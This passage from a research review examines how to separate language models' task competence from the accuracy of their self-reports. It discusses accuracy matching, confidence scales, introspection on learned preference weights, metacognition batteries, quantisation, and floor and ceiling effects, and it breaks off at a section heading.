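A researcher can try to keep accuracy equal from the start instead of correcting for it afterwards. Psychologists do this with a staircase, which adjusts difficulty automatically. Fleming and colleagues used one in their lesion study, and *Intention offloading*, a study of reminders, used one to hold accuracy on its perceptual tasks at about 70%. For a language model doing arithmetic, the researcher can give the ablated model shorter sums until it is right as often as the intact one. The drop in difficulty then measures the damage to competence, and the researcher can compare the two models' AUROC2 scores directly.

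Matching models' accuracy after seeing their answers can hide a difference in competence. Suppose an ablated model has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 sums right, and it gets 500 right. To match the intact model's 80% accuracy, a researcher discards 375 of the sums the ablated model got wrong. The remaining 625 include 500 right answers, which is exactly 80%. But if the model tries those 625 sums again, it will get only about half of them right, because discarding wrong answers selected for good luck and didn't change the model's competence.

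The self-report score, AUROC2, will also be lower than for a model that is really 80% accurate, because many of the right answers in the selected set are flukes that self-monitoring could not have identified. The researcher would then report that the ablation spared the task and impaired self-knowledge. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes the same error in studies of unconscious perception, where researchers often analyse only the participants or trials that showed no awareness. Some of these scored low by chance and would show more awareness if tested again. Researchers can avoid the error by choosing questions based on a property known in advance, such as the number of digits, and by setting the difficulty on one batch of questions and measuring the scores on another.

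Even when done properly, matching uses different questions in the two conditions, and the new ones may make self-report easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the ablation. It also tempts researchers to mix easy and hard questions until average accuracy matches. Rahnev warns that mixing conditions can strongly distort the scores. Suppose a model gets 95% of short sums and 50% of long ones right, and reports high confidence on every short sum and low confidence on every long one. Its AUROC2 is 0.5 within each kind but 0.78 for an equal mixture, and the increase comes entirely from the difference in confidence between short and long sums.

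Matching needs fewer assumptions about the evidence than statistical correction, but it changes the questions. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, a result that holds under both is much more convincing. *Intention offloading* combined them by matching with a staircase and then scoring confidence with the M-ratio. When an intervention leaves accuracy unchanged on the original questions, neither method is necessary and AUROC2 is enough.

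### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Cacioli measures confidence using token probabilities, which are not self-reports in the ordinary sense. They come from the process that produces the answer, and partly measure how predictable its wording is. Cacioli describes them as a measure of fluency and does not claim that a model with a high score "knows that it knows". The probabilities could remain informative even in a model that could no longer describe its own confidence.

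Park and colleagues used a measure in between. They asked the model whether it knew the answer and calculated

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

from the probabilities of the two possible replies. This is still a response to a question about the model itself, but it can reveal differences that a one-word reply hides. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% on one question and 99% on another produces the same word both times. Qwen2.5 3B's yes-or-no replies had a sensitivity of only 0.29, and its AUROC2 on this continuous measure was 0.601, so its confidence was slightly informative.

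When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, models use very few of the available numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. When many answers share the same rating, confidence is less able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

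It also makes calibration error unstable. For GPT-5.2 on general-knowledge questions, the same replies gave an error of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins that held equal numbers of answers.

Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which gave a higher M-ratio than the usual scale in every model they tested. The M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, they calculated d′ from the confidence ratings rather than from the task, so Cacioli's objection to the M-ratio applies here. The calibration results are also uncertain, because the size of the improvement depends on how the ratings are binned. With bins of equal width, the new scale reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on general knowledge from 0.082 to 0.054, but with equal numbers of ratings in each bin, the error fell only from 0.051 to 0.048.

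A scale from 60 to 100 lowered GPT-5.2's M-ratio much more, to 0.69. Some of this drop may come from the scoring. Dai and Wang converted every rating to a fraction of the available range and counted those above a fixed cut-off, either 0.9 or 0.95, as high confidence. A rating of 95 converts to 0.95 on the usual scale but to 0.875 on the shorter one. If GPT-5.2 kept giving its most common rating, 95, on the shorter scale, those ratings would fall below the 0.9 cut-off even if its self-knowledge had not changed.

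An ablation could have a similar effect by changing which round numbers a model tends to give. Researchers should therefore keep the scale and cut-offs fixed and look at the distribution of ratings in each condition. Recording the yes-or-no probabilities alongside the stated numbers helps show whether an ablation has impaired self-knowledge or only the model's use of numbers.

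## Impairing self-report while the task stays intact

Several experiments have produced models that do a task well but describe themselves inaccurately. The clearest use arbitrary preferences, which a model can't guess from the question alone and can report accurately only if it has learned them.

### Hidden weights and reported weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, devised the method and tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. (This is Dillon Plunkett, not the Kim Plunkett who lesioned networks with Juola.) It has four steps:

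1. The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100.
2. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each shopper, who always takes the option with the higher total Σ wᵢoᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
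3. Each model made 50 new choices for each shopper. From these the researchers estimated the weights that the model was really using, by logistic regression, a standard way of working out how much each attribute sways a choice.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the model to consider such a choice and to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged ten replies.

Because the choices and the reports came from separate conversations, the model could not look back at its choices and infer its weights from them.

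| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights and weights used in choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used and weights reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The original model, the one OpenAI supplied before the preference training, is needed to interpret the trained model's score. The preference training was imperfect, so a trained model's choices might still partly follow ordinary taste, such as a liking for large condos, and reports of ordinary taste would match that part of its behaviour. If the reports are unrelated to the hidden weights, their correlation with the choices can still be as high as √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the choices and the hidden weights. For GPT-4o this limit is √(1 − 0.84²) = 0.54, the same as its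 actual score, so the score alone could not show that GPT-4o was reporting anything it had learned. The original model's reports rule out this explanation, because they express ordinary taste and barely correlate with the trained model's choices.

For the self-report training, the researchers gave each model the hidden weights of 50 shoppers as examples of correct reports and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. The resulting correlations, about 0.75, are close to the highest measured in people, about 0.80. The training also helped with 100 new shoppers for whom the models had learned no preferences and chose as they naturally would, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This improvement is harder to interpret because an outsider could guess many natural preferences. The models may only have become better at expressing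 common sense on a scale from −100 to 100.

Self-report clearly has room to improve after a model has learned to choose. To show a dissociation, researchers would also have to measure the choices again after the self-report training and find them unchanged. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights from choices made before that training, at least for the natural preferences.

Two members of the team, Morris and Plunkett (2025), have since described a more basic problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Fine-tuning may teach a model a preference and, by a separate route, teach it to describe that preference correctly. They compare this to someone who correctly says they are relying on a mental shortcut, but only because they have read that people generally do. If the same training produces the choices and the reports separately, a researcher could easily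 damage one and spare the other. This would separate two learned habits but reveal little about self-knowledge.

### Two checkpoints of one model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose weights are public, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They left the original weights unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to each layer. A researcher can remove all or part of an adapter and see which abilities the model loses.

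They used two scores. Decision performance is the correlation between the weights a model uses and the hidden weights. Faithfulness is the correlation between the weights it uses and the weights it reports, so a model can be faithful about preferences that it was never supposed to have. Training included only choices, never reports. Here are two checkpoints of the largest model, which has 32 billion weights:

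| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model chooses well but describes its choices badly. By checkpoint 3000, it does both well, although it has never been shown a correct report.

All five model sizes, from 0.6 billion parameters up, reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest recovered any substantial faithfulness. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness scores, meaning they tended to report liking what they avoided.

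A partial replication on Google's Gemma 4 models gave a similar contrast without the delay. Across 15 training set-ups, only runs of the 31-billion-parameter model reached both a decision performance of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In every other run with strong decision performance, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. Within a run, either the two scores rose together or faithfulness stayed low.

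### Where the preferences are stored

To find out what had changed between the Qwen checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter's layers in sequence and measured the effect on the scores. The faithful checkpoint's scores changed five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one's, which suggests that the learned preferences had moved towards the start of the network. The researchers speculate that a model already has machinery for putting what it knows into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if it comes from an early enough layer.

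They tested the idea on the model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which had failed to become faithful when every layer had a trainable adapter. When they put adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model's reports became markedly more accurate. To check whether this was simply because the smaller adapters had fewer weights, they also trained only the last 20 layers. Faithfulness was then about zero, although the number of trainable layers was the same as when they trained the first 20.

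This is the best evidence so far that an intervention can impair self-report and leave the task largely intact. The conditions share the same starting model and training examples, and differ only in where the model may learn. But all these runs used the same random seed, and the error bars show variation between shoppers. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much the result varies between runs.

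Next, the researchers looked for a sign of faithfulness that does not require reading the reports. They froze the 32-billion-parameter model at each of the two checkpoints and trained a very small adapter on top for a single new shopper. The two adapters in each pair had the same data, settings and starting values, and differed only in the checkpoint underneath. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models had a decision performance of at least 0.9, but faithfulness was below 0.3 for the early model and above 0.9 for the late one.

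For each model, the researchers turned the small adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in output. They did this separately for choices and reports, producing two lists of importance scores. Attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between these lists. It equals 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and is near 0 if the lists are unrelated. Attribution similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36).

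By these scores, layer 38 of 64 was the most important for reports in both groups. For choices, it was layer 38 in the faithful models but layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. A more direct test gave a consistent result. The researchers kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one activity, switched off the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other activity remained. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to retain a given share of that effect.

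If this is right, the unfaithful models' ability to report may be intact, but they choose using a preference that the reporting machinery does not read. So an engineer trying to fix such a model should look at where it stores the preference, not for a damaged introspective component.

Atkinson and colleagues chose the pairs for having equal competence and unequal faithfulness, so the pairs cannot show how often that combination arises. The difference in attribution similarity did persist in ten randomly chosen pairs, at 0.21. It applies to groups better than to individuals, because the faithful models' scores varied widely (standard deviation 0.26) and overlapped with the others' scores. Within the unfaithful checkpoint, similarity was slightly higher for shoppers whose preferences the model reported better, but the correlation was only 0.20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded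 zero. All of these results concern preferences over five attributes whose effects add up, and a model's reasons for refusing a request or recommending a treatment may not have such a simple form.

### Could one factor explain the two checkpoints?

The model's reports at checkpoint 1000 must have been poor, because noise in its choices cannot account for a faithfulness score as low as 0.25. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights a model used from only 16 choices per shopper, and no report can match a noisy estimate perfectly. But if the model had reported the hidden weights exactly, its faithfulness would have equalled its decision performance, 0.82.

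The comparison between the checkpoints is still only a single dissociation. If returning to the earlier checkpoint is treated as a lesion that undoes the last 2,000 steps of training, the lesion lowers faithfulness by 0.58 and decision performance by 0.10. Since both fall, the amount of training could determine both scores if accurate self-report takes longer to learn than the task.

The task is not quite intact either. Squaring the correlation between the hidden weights and the model's own weights gives the share of variation in one set that the other explains. The hidden weights leave 33% of the variation in the model's own weights unexplained at checkpoint 1000 and 15% at checkpoint 3000. By this measure, the model's errors more than halved, so its competence was still improving considerably.

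The Gemma runs are more informative about training, since models with equally strong decision performance had very different faithfulness. They do not rule out a single factor either, because decision performance may level off near 0.9 while the factor that drives it keeps rising and improving self-report.

The layer-freezing experiment might do better. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a decision performance of about 0.9 with adapters on every layer, and at least 0.75 with adapters on the first 10 or more. If one of the early-layer models with faithful reports chose reliably worse than the full model, the scores would cross, with the full model better at choosing and the early-layer model better at reporting. By the monotonicity theorem, no single quantity that helps both could produce that result. This argument would first require checking whether the reports reflect leftover common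 sense, because at a decision performance of 0.75, reports of ordinary taste could reach a faithfulness of √(1 − 0.75²) = 0.66. Comparing the reports with the hidden weights as well as with the choices would exclude this possibility.

### The untrained model

The same study seems to contain a much larger crossover. Before any preference training, every Qwen model except the smallest was more faithful than chance, and the larger models were more faithful. Atkinson and colleagues describe the 32-billion-parameter model's starting faithfulness as moderate; for comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.46 on its natural preferences. The 32-billion-parameter model's decision performance must have started close to zero, because the hidden weights were random. Early training then raised decision performance sharply while faithfulness collapsed.

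| Stage of the 32-billion model | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 0 | moderate |
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues do not interpret their results as a reversed association, the stricter pattern that Dunn and Kirsner proposed, and that interpretation fails on closer inspection. The three stages seem to fit the pattern because the untrained model is better at self-report, checkpoint 1000 is better at the task, and both scores then rise by checkpoint 3000.

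They suggest that the untrained models use the same common sense in their choices and their reports. Suppose, for example, that a model choosing hotels gives the same report at every stage of training.

| Attribute | Weight reported throughout | Weight used before training | Weight used after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | −60 | −60 | 80 |
| Room size | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Guest rating | 100 | 100 | −10 |
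| Noise | −40 | −40 | −100 |
| Age of building | −20 | −20 | 20 |

If the last column contains the hidden weights, decision performance rises from 0.02 to 1 and faithfulness falls from 1 to 0.02. This almost perfect crossover occurs without any change in the model's reports. Faithfulness measures the agreement between choices and reports, so it falls because the choices change. The reports were never evidence of introspective access, since anyone who knows what people like in a hotel could have written them.

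The other half of the crossover is no better as evidence of a dissociation. The untrained model scores badly because the researchers compare its choices with random weights it has had no chance to learn, not because its choices are impaired.

The same limit on leftover common sense applies to the trained checkpoints. At checkpoint 1000, reports of ordinary taste could have a faithfulness of up to √(1 − 0.82²) = 0.57, so ordinary taste alone could explain the actual score of 0.25. At checkpoint 3000, the limit is 0.39 and the actual score is 0.83, so the reports must by then reflect what the model learned.

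Unchanged reports would explain faithfulness falling to about zero on average, but it fell below zero in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. It also fell below zero in the 14-billion model when the researchers froze only the first 5, 10 or 15 layers and trained the rest. Training must therefore have changed these models' reports systematically. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that later layers store preferences in a form that makes the reporting machinery produce inaccurate reports, but they call this speculative.

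All the scores so far come from models that answered immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning before answering, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, without the early collapse. This result comes from one training run and has no error bars. The model may use its reasoning to consider a few sample choices and work out what it prefers, in which case the unfaithful checkpoint lacks only immediate access to its preferences. But reasoning also affects the choices. Early in training, a model that reasons might keep choosing by common sense, so its common-sense reports would remain accurate. Scoring reports made with reasoning against choices made without it would help to separate these explanations.

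### Models of similar skill

Researchers can also look for models that already differ in self-knowledge. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models with a method adapted from animal research, in which the subject may decline a question instead of stating its confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate did on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should hand those over.

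Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, after adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded about 0.3. The decisions' correlation with how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, a more direct sign of uncertainty, reached nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, but some models of similar capability differed noticeably. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than their general ability would suggest. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to raise the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

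OpenAI's models were generally reluctant to delegate, sometimes even to a teammate with a perfect record, so GPT-5's results don't clearly show impaired self-monitoring with intact competence. A model may have a good sense of its own errors and still answer. Models also misread the visible cues. Several delegated more often when the question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

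In the other test, the Second Chance Game, Ackerman tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to predict what it would have said. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman could not attribute to another strategy, such as answering more randomly. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Models that succeeded in one game did not reliably succeed in the other, so a model's sense of whether it knows an answer may be separate from its ability to predict what it will answer. That would be a division within self-knowledge, and it would not show how either ability relates to task competence.

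A larger comparison, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas. On five of the six tasks, each model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score, the withdraw delta, is the share of wrong answers the model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew. This equals H₂ − F₂, with "keep" in place of "I know".

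| Model | Rank by accuracy | Rank by withdraw delta | Withdraw delta (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1st | 9th | 14.6 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 4th | 18th | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6th | 19th | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7th | 5th | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9th | 1st | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13th | 2nd | 31.6 |

Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, but accuracy and the withdraw delta had a correlation of 0.16 across all 20 models, which suggests little relation. The paper also cites the inverted ranking in Cacioli's earlier study of four models as independent support, but that ranking depended heavily on the faulty grader.

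Some of the individual scores rest on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a withdraw delta of 93 points on the number-comparison task, where it got only two of the 88 questions wrong (97.7% accuracy). Without that task, its average delta would fall from 39.4 points over five tasks to about 26 over four.

The sixth task tested regulation, meaning what a model does before it answers. The model could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Across the 20 models, the share of questions answered directly had a correlation of only 0.17 with the withdraw delta. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, so the true relation could be fairly strong. Cacioli therefore relies more on individual cases such as Sonnet, which was best at withdrawing its errors but answered 98.6% of the questions directly.

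That is weak evidence of poor regulation, because a hint can never earn more than half credit. A model should therefore answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right, and Sonnet usually was right, scoring 0.91 on this task. The withdraw delta also reflects sensitivity, while the share of direct answers reflects readiness to commit, so there is little reason to expect the two to be closely related even if one mechanism handles both monitoring and regulation.

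Comparisons between finished models are also weaker than interventions because two companies' models differ in size, training data and later training, and in how readily they withdraw an answer or ask for help. Any of these differences could lower a self-report score. The theorem about crossed scores is also hard to apply, because an underlying process may affect the scores differently in different models. Comparing models from the same company doesn't give a consistent pattern either. On the battery's calibration task, the withdraw delta fell with size in three Qwen models, rose with size in three GPT-5.4 models and hardly changed in three Gemma models.

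DeepSeek's models are a closer match, but a difference in how readily they withdraw answers can hide whether their self-knowledge differs. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, got every answer right on four of the tasks and then withdrew more than 90% of them. DeepSeek V3.2, which does not reason at such length, kept 97.8% of its answers on the calibration task. R1 seems to fit what Singh and colleagues describe as the typical sign of a failure in second-order processing, a correct answer with misjudged confidence, but it may simply be cautious. Since R1 made no errors on those four tasks, they can't show whether it would have withdrawn wrong answers more often than right ones.

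## Impairing the task while self-report stays intact

The opposite case, in which a model gets worse at a task but still reports its performance accurately, is harder to produce because a report about a task usually draws on the same knowledge as the task. A model that can no longer recall the capital of Bhutan may also be unable to recognize that "Kathmandu" is wrong. Most interventions that seem to avoid this problem change the model's behavior without removing its knowledge.

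### What counts as preserved self-knowledge

If a model's ability to report on itself survives an ablation that impairs its task performance, its reports should change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an ablation reduces this to 400. Before the ablation, it claimed to know 90% of the answers it got right and 20% of those it got wrong. If it keeps making the same claims, many of them are now false. To stay as accurate as before, it must stop claiming to know most of the 400 answers it has lost.

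| Reports after the ablation | Claims among 400 answers still right | Claims among 400 lost answers | Claims among 200 answers always wrong | Reports that match the result | AUROC2, all questions | AUROC2, the 800 once answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 90% | 90% | 20% | 56% | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" every time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Updated | 90% | 20% | 20% | 84% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

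Only the updated reports show preserved self-knowledge. The unchanged reports still score above chance overall because they identify the 200 questions that the model could never answer. The last column removes this advantage by including only questions the model used to answer correctly and measuring whether it can tell which ones it now gets wrong.

The model also has to predict its failures better than an observer, who can know a lot about what damage removes. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight open models in seven ways. Some were random, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers. Others were methods that companies use to make models cheaper to run: pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Facts with rare answers tended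 to disappear first. For capital cities, the model's answer tended to survive better when the country and its capital occurred together more often in a large collection of text (a correlation of 0.42).

The losses were similar across models too. Wang and Bagci tested a compressed model on four tasks to estimate how badly compression had damaged it, then predicted its accuracy from how fragile each task was in other model families. The median error was about 12 percentage points, almost the same as when they used the model's own fragilities. A damaged model that becomes less confident about obscure capitals may therefore be applying a rule that anyone could apply. For a fair comparison, an outside observer should know how common each answer is and which facts similar models lost under similar damage.

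### Errors from random sampling

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way to make a model less accurate. The network gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 80%, "Sydney" 15% and "Melbourne" 5%. At T = 2 the same scores give 59%, 26% and 15%. The model now names the wrong city about twice as often, although the network has computed exactly the same thing. A program that always picked the most probable token would answer "Canberra" at either setting. In a longer answer, one unlucky token can mislead the forward passes that follow, but the weights still contain the knowledge.

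In Cacioli's study of four open models, accuracy fell as the temperature rose. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the information score varied by 0.027 in Gemma 2, 0.016 in Llama 3 Instruct and 0.009 in Mistral. These variations are smaller than the width of the confidence interval around each model's score at a temperature of 1.0, so they could be noise. In the fourth model, Llama 3 Base, the score varied by 0.103, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

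Cacioli describes the result as a dissociation between accuracy and metacognitive information. But the study measured confidence by token probability, which is not a self-report. When the program happens to pick "Sydney", the confidence score automatically falls because that token has a low probability. No part of the model has to detect the error. This may explain the Llama 3 Base result, if a larger share of its errors at high temperatures came from chance picks of low-probability tokens.

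A model's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to these probabilities. In a separate test of seven models with 3 to 9 billion weights, Cacioli found that token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in stated confidence. A better experiment would sample the answers at a high temperature and then ask the model, at a low temperature, which of them were right. It would still need a comparison with an observer that only reads the answers, because another copy of the model could recognize "Sydney" as a mistake without having made it.

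### Format errors and visible failures

An ablated model may also retain more knowledge than its answers show, even though ablation changes the network. Wang and Bagci asked each question in several formats, and the damaged models did especially badly when they had to write the answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of their errors in this format broke the template, and 79% of those errors still contained the right answer. When they asked the same damaged model for the answer alone, it got 69% of the failed questions right.

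A strict grader would count these failures as lost knowledge. If the model also claimed to know the answers, the grader would count those accurate claims as overconfidence. Before concluding that competence has fallen, a researcher should therefore ask for the answer alone, try the questions as multiple choice, and check whether the right answer appears anywhere in the reply.

Some failures are so obvious that reporting them takes no self-knowledge. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judged their own success after acting in simulated environments. The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.95 in both ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping), but only 0.72 in AppWorld (everyday apps). A failed attempt in ALFWorld usually ends because the model has run out of steps, and WebShop displays the score after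 a purchase, but a failed attempt in AppWorld can look like a successful one.

An ablation that makes a model produce gibberish would have the same problem. The model's task score would collapse and its self-reports would be excellent, since anyone reading the gibberish could tell it was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test of confidence needs silent failures, ones the transcript does not reveal. Damaging the weights can cause such failures. Wang and Bagci found that their damaged models' errors were typically fluent answers in the requested form.

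### Confidence that outlasts ability

When a loss of ability produces no obvious error, models often remain overconfident. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compares several ways of reducing ability: using a smaller model, degrading its memory, cutting its reasoning short and quantising it. Within narrow ranges of damage, confidence stayed high despite a substantial loss of capability. Partial or outdated memories caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance did. A plausible reason is that a partial memory still produces an answer that looks familiar to the model, whereas a missing one does not.

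Confidence stays high but is no longer accurate, as in the first row of the table, so this result does not show self-report surviving damage to the task. The study also found that models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in overconfidence. This supports its conclusion that self-knowledge is partly separable from capability, but only as evidence for the other half of the dissociation, in which self-report is impaired and the task is spared.

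Wang and Bagci also found that confidence, measured as the probability of a model's preferred option, fell more slowly than accuracy as the damage increased. They then looked for a warning sign that would work without an answer key, such as broken templates or low probability assigned to ordinary text. None of the three signals they tested was a good predictor of how much content a new model had lost.

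An overconfident model may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but its stated percentages would give users little warning that it had deteriorated. Even undamaged models can be slow to revise their estimates. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people and four language models took quizzes and then estimated how well they had done. Only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations.

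In a few comparisons between whole models, the model that is worse at the task reports on itself at least as well. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 71% and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 89%, but the older model's stated confidence was better at identifying its own errors (AUROC of 0.69 against 0.59). This is a crossover in actual self-reports, but it may be due more to the errors than to the models' self-knowledge. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed only about 116 problems, and the mistakes that a stronger programmer still makes may be harder to notice. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, the newer model was better both at the task (58% against 31%) and at identifying its errors (AUROC of 0.83 against 0.70).

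### Quantisation

Quantisation allows a cleaner comparison because the researcher tests the same model at two levels of precision. Cacioli's *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3 8B Instruct at full 16-bit precision with a compressed version at roughly 5 bits per weight. Both versions answered factual questions in four subject areas. Cacioli ranked the subjects by M-ratio and found no correlation between the two versions' rankings. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio in the compressed model, at 0.61, and the highest in the full one, at 1.54. Ranking the subjects by AUROC2 gave the same order for both versions.

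Cacioli later raised an objection to using M-ratio for open-ended questions, and it invalidates the M-ratio result. In the four-model study, M-ratios for such questions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the spread of confidence among wrong answers relative to its spread among right ones. Compression could change this relative spread without affecting self-knowledge. Cacioli's project page still presents the reshuffled M-ratios as the main finding, though it also advises relying on AUROC2. The study came out a few months before Cacioli corrected the grader that had rejected long answers, so the same error may affect its scores.

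The matching AUROC2 rankings are modest evidence of stability, because two random orderings of four subjects agree one time in 24, and the scores can change without changing the ranking.

Ordinary quantisation is also a weak lesion. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five model architectures on four reasoning benchmarks, and the largest drop in accuracy was 3.1 percentage points. Quantisation can also impair error detection while sparing the task, which is the opposite of what this test needs. In the vision-language models tested by *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), it barely changed accuracy but reduced the AUROC for detecting errors from the models' internal probabilities from 0.95 to 0.80.

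Harsher compression does reduce accuracy, but it damages everything together. Wang and Bagci found that a single formula gave a good description of the losses under each kind of damage:

c = exp(−n × h),

where c is the share of a task's score above chance that remains, h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. If a self-report score followed the same formula with its own n, increasing the damage would always lower both scores, and they could never cross. Wang and Bagci did not fit the formula to self-reports. Still, it suggests that random damage and general compression are poor ways to look for this half of a double dissociation, and that researchers need an intervention aimed at particular knowledge.

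### Floor and ceiling effects

A self-report score can stay the same after a model is damaged because it was already near chance. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined the language model that Apple runs on its devices. The model's average stated confidence was 98.8 out of 100, and its AUROC was 0.47, slightly below chance. Its ratings were so close to the maximum that they did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If an ablation halved this model's accuracy and left its AUROC at 0.47, a researcher could report that self-knowledge was unaffected, although the model had none before the ablation.

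Small models often give uninformative confidence ratings. In Cacioli's test of seven models, an average of 91.7% of ratings were at the top of the scale, and two models never gave a low rating in more than 500 trials. When Cacioli replaced the numbers with ten verbal categories, accuracy in most of the models fell from 59–76% to 0.2–4.2%, a far larger drop than ordinary quantisation causes. Researchers should therefore check that the undamaged model's confidence ratings are informative and that asking for them does not change its answers. Cacioli's screening method gives stable results with 100 to 150 questions.

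The two scores also have different chance levels. Accuracy on a free-response task can fall to 0, but an uninformative AUROC2 is 0.5. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 0.80 to 0.40 and AUROC2 from 0.70 to 0.60. The drop in accuracy looks four times as large, but each score has lost half of its distance above chance. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which abilities are most fragile. In nine of them, the difference shrank, vanished or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks in the same format. In one study, longer inputs lowered Mistral 7B's score by 34 points on a free-response mathematics test and by 20 on a multiple-choice knowledge test. After correction for chance, the model had lost 48% of its mathematics score and 70% of its knowledge score.

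Severe damage also makes the AUROC2 estimate less precise. If a model gets only 20 of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is around 0.05, because the estimate depends on those 20 answers. With 500 right and 500 wrong, it is about 0.015. The best intervention for this purpose leaves the model with many right answers and many wrong ones.

Severe damage also makes indiscriminate modesty look like self-knowledge. If the ablation in the opening example had left only 100 right answers, a model that said "I don't know" every time would have given correct self-reports on 90% of the questions, compared with 88% for the intact model. A statement such as "I am often wrong" can be true of a damaged model without identifying any particular error, and the model could have learned from its training data that language models make mistakes.

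A damaged model's correct estimate of its overall accuracy would not be strong evidence that its self-knowledge is intact, because an outsider can often make a good estimate too. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked open models to predict their accuracy on different visual skills. Without a record of past answers, their predictions were off by an average of 22 percentage points. A simple formula that combined a model's results on just two questions per skill with other models' average accuracy was off by 7.5 points. A damaged model would have to be more accurate than that kind of outside estimate or, better still, identify which questions it will get wrong.

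### Models trained to write insecure code

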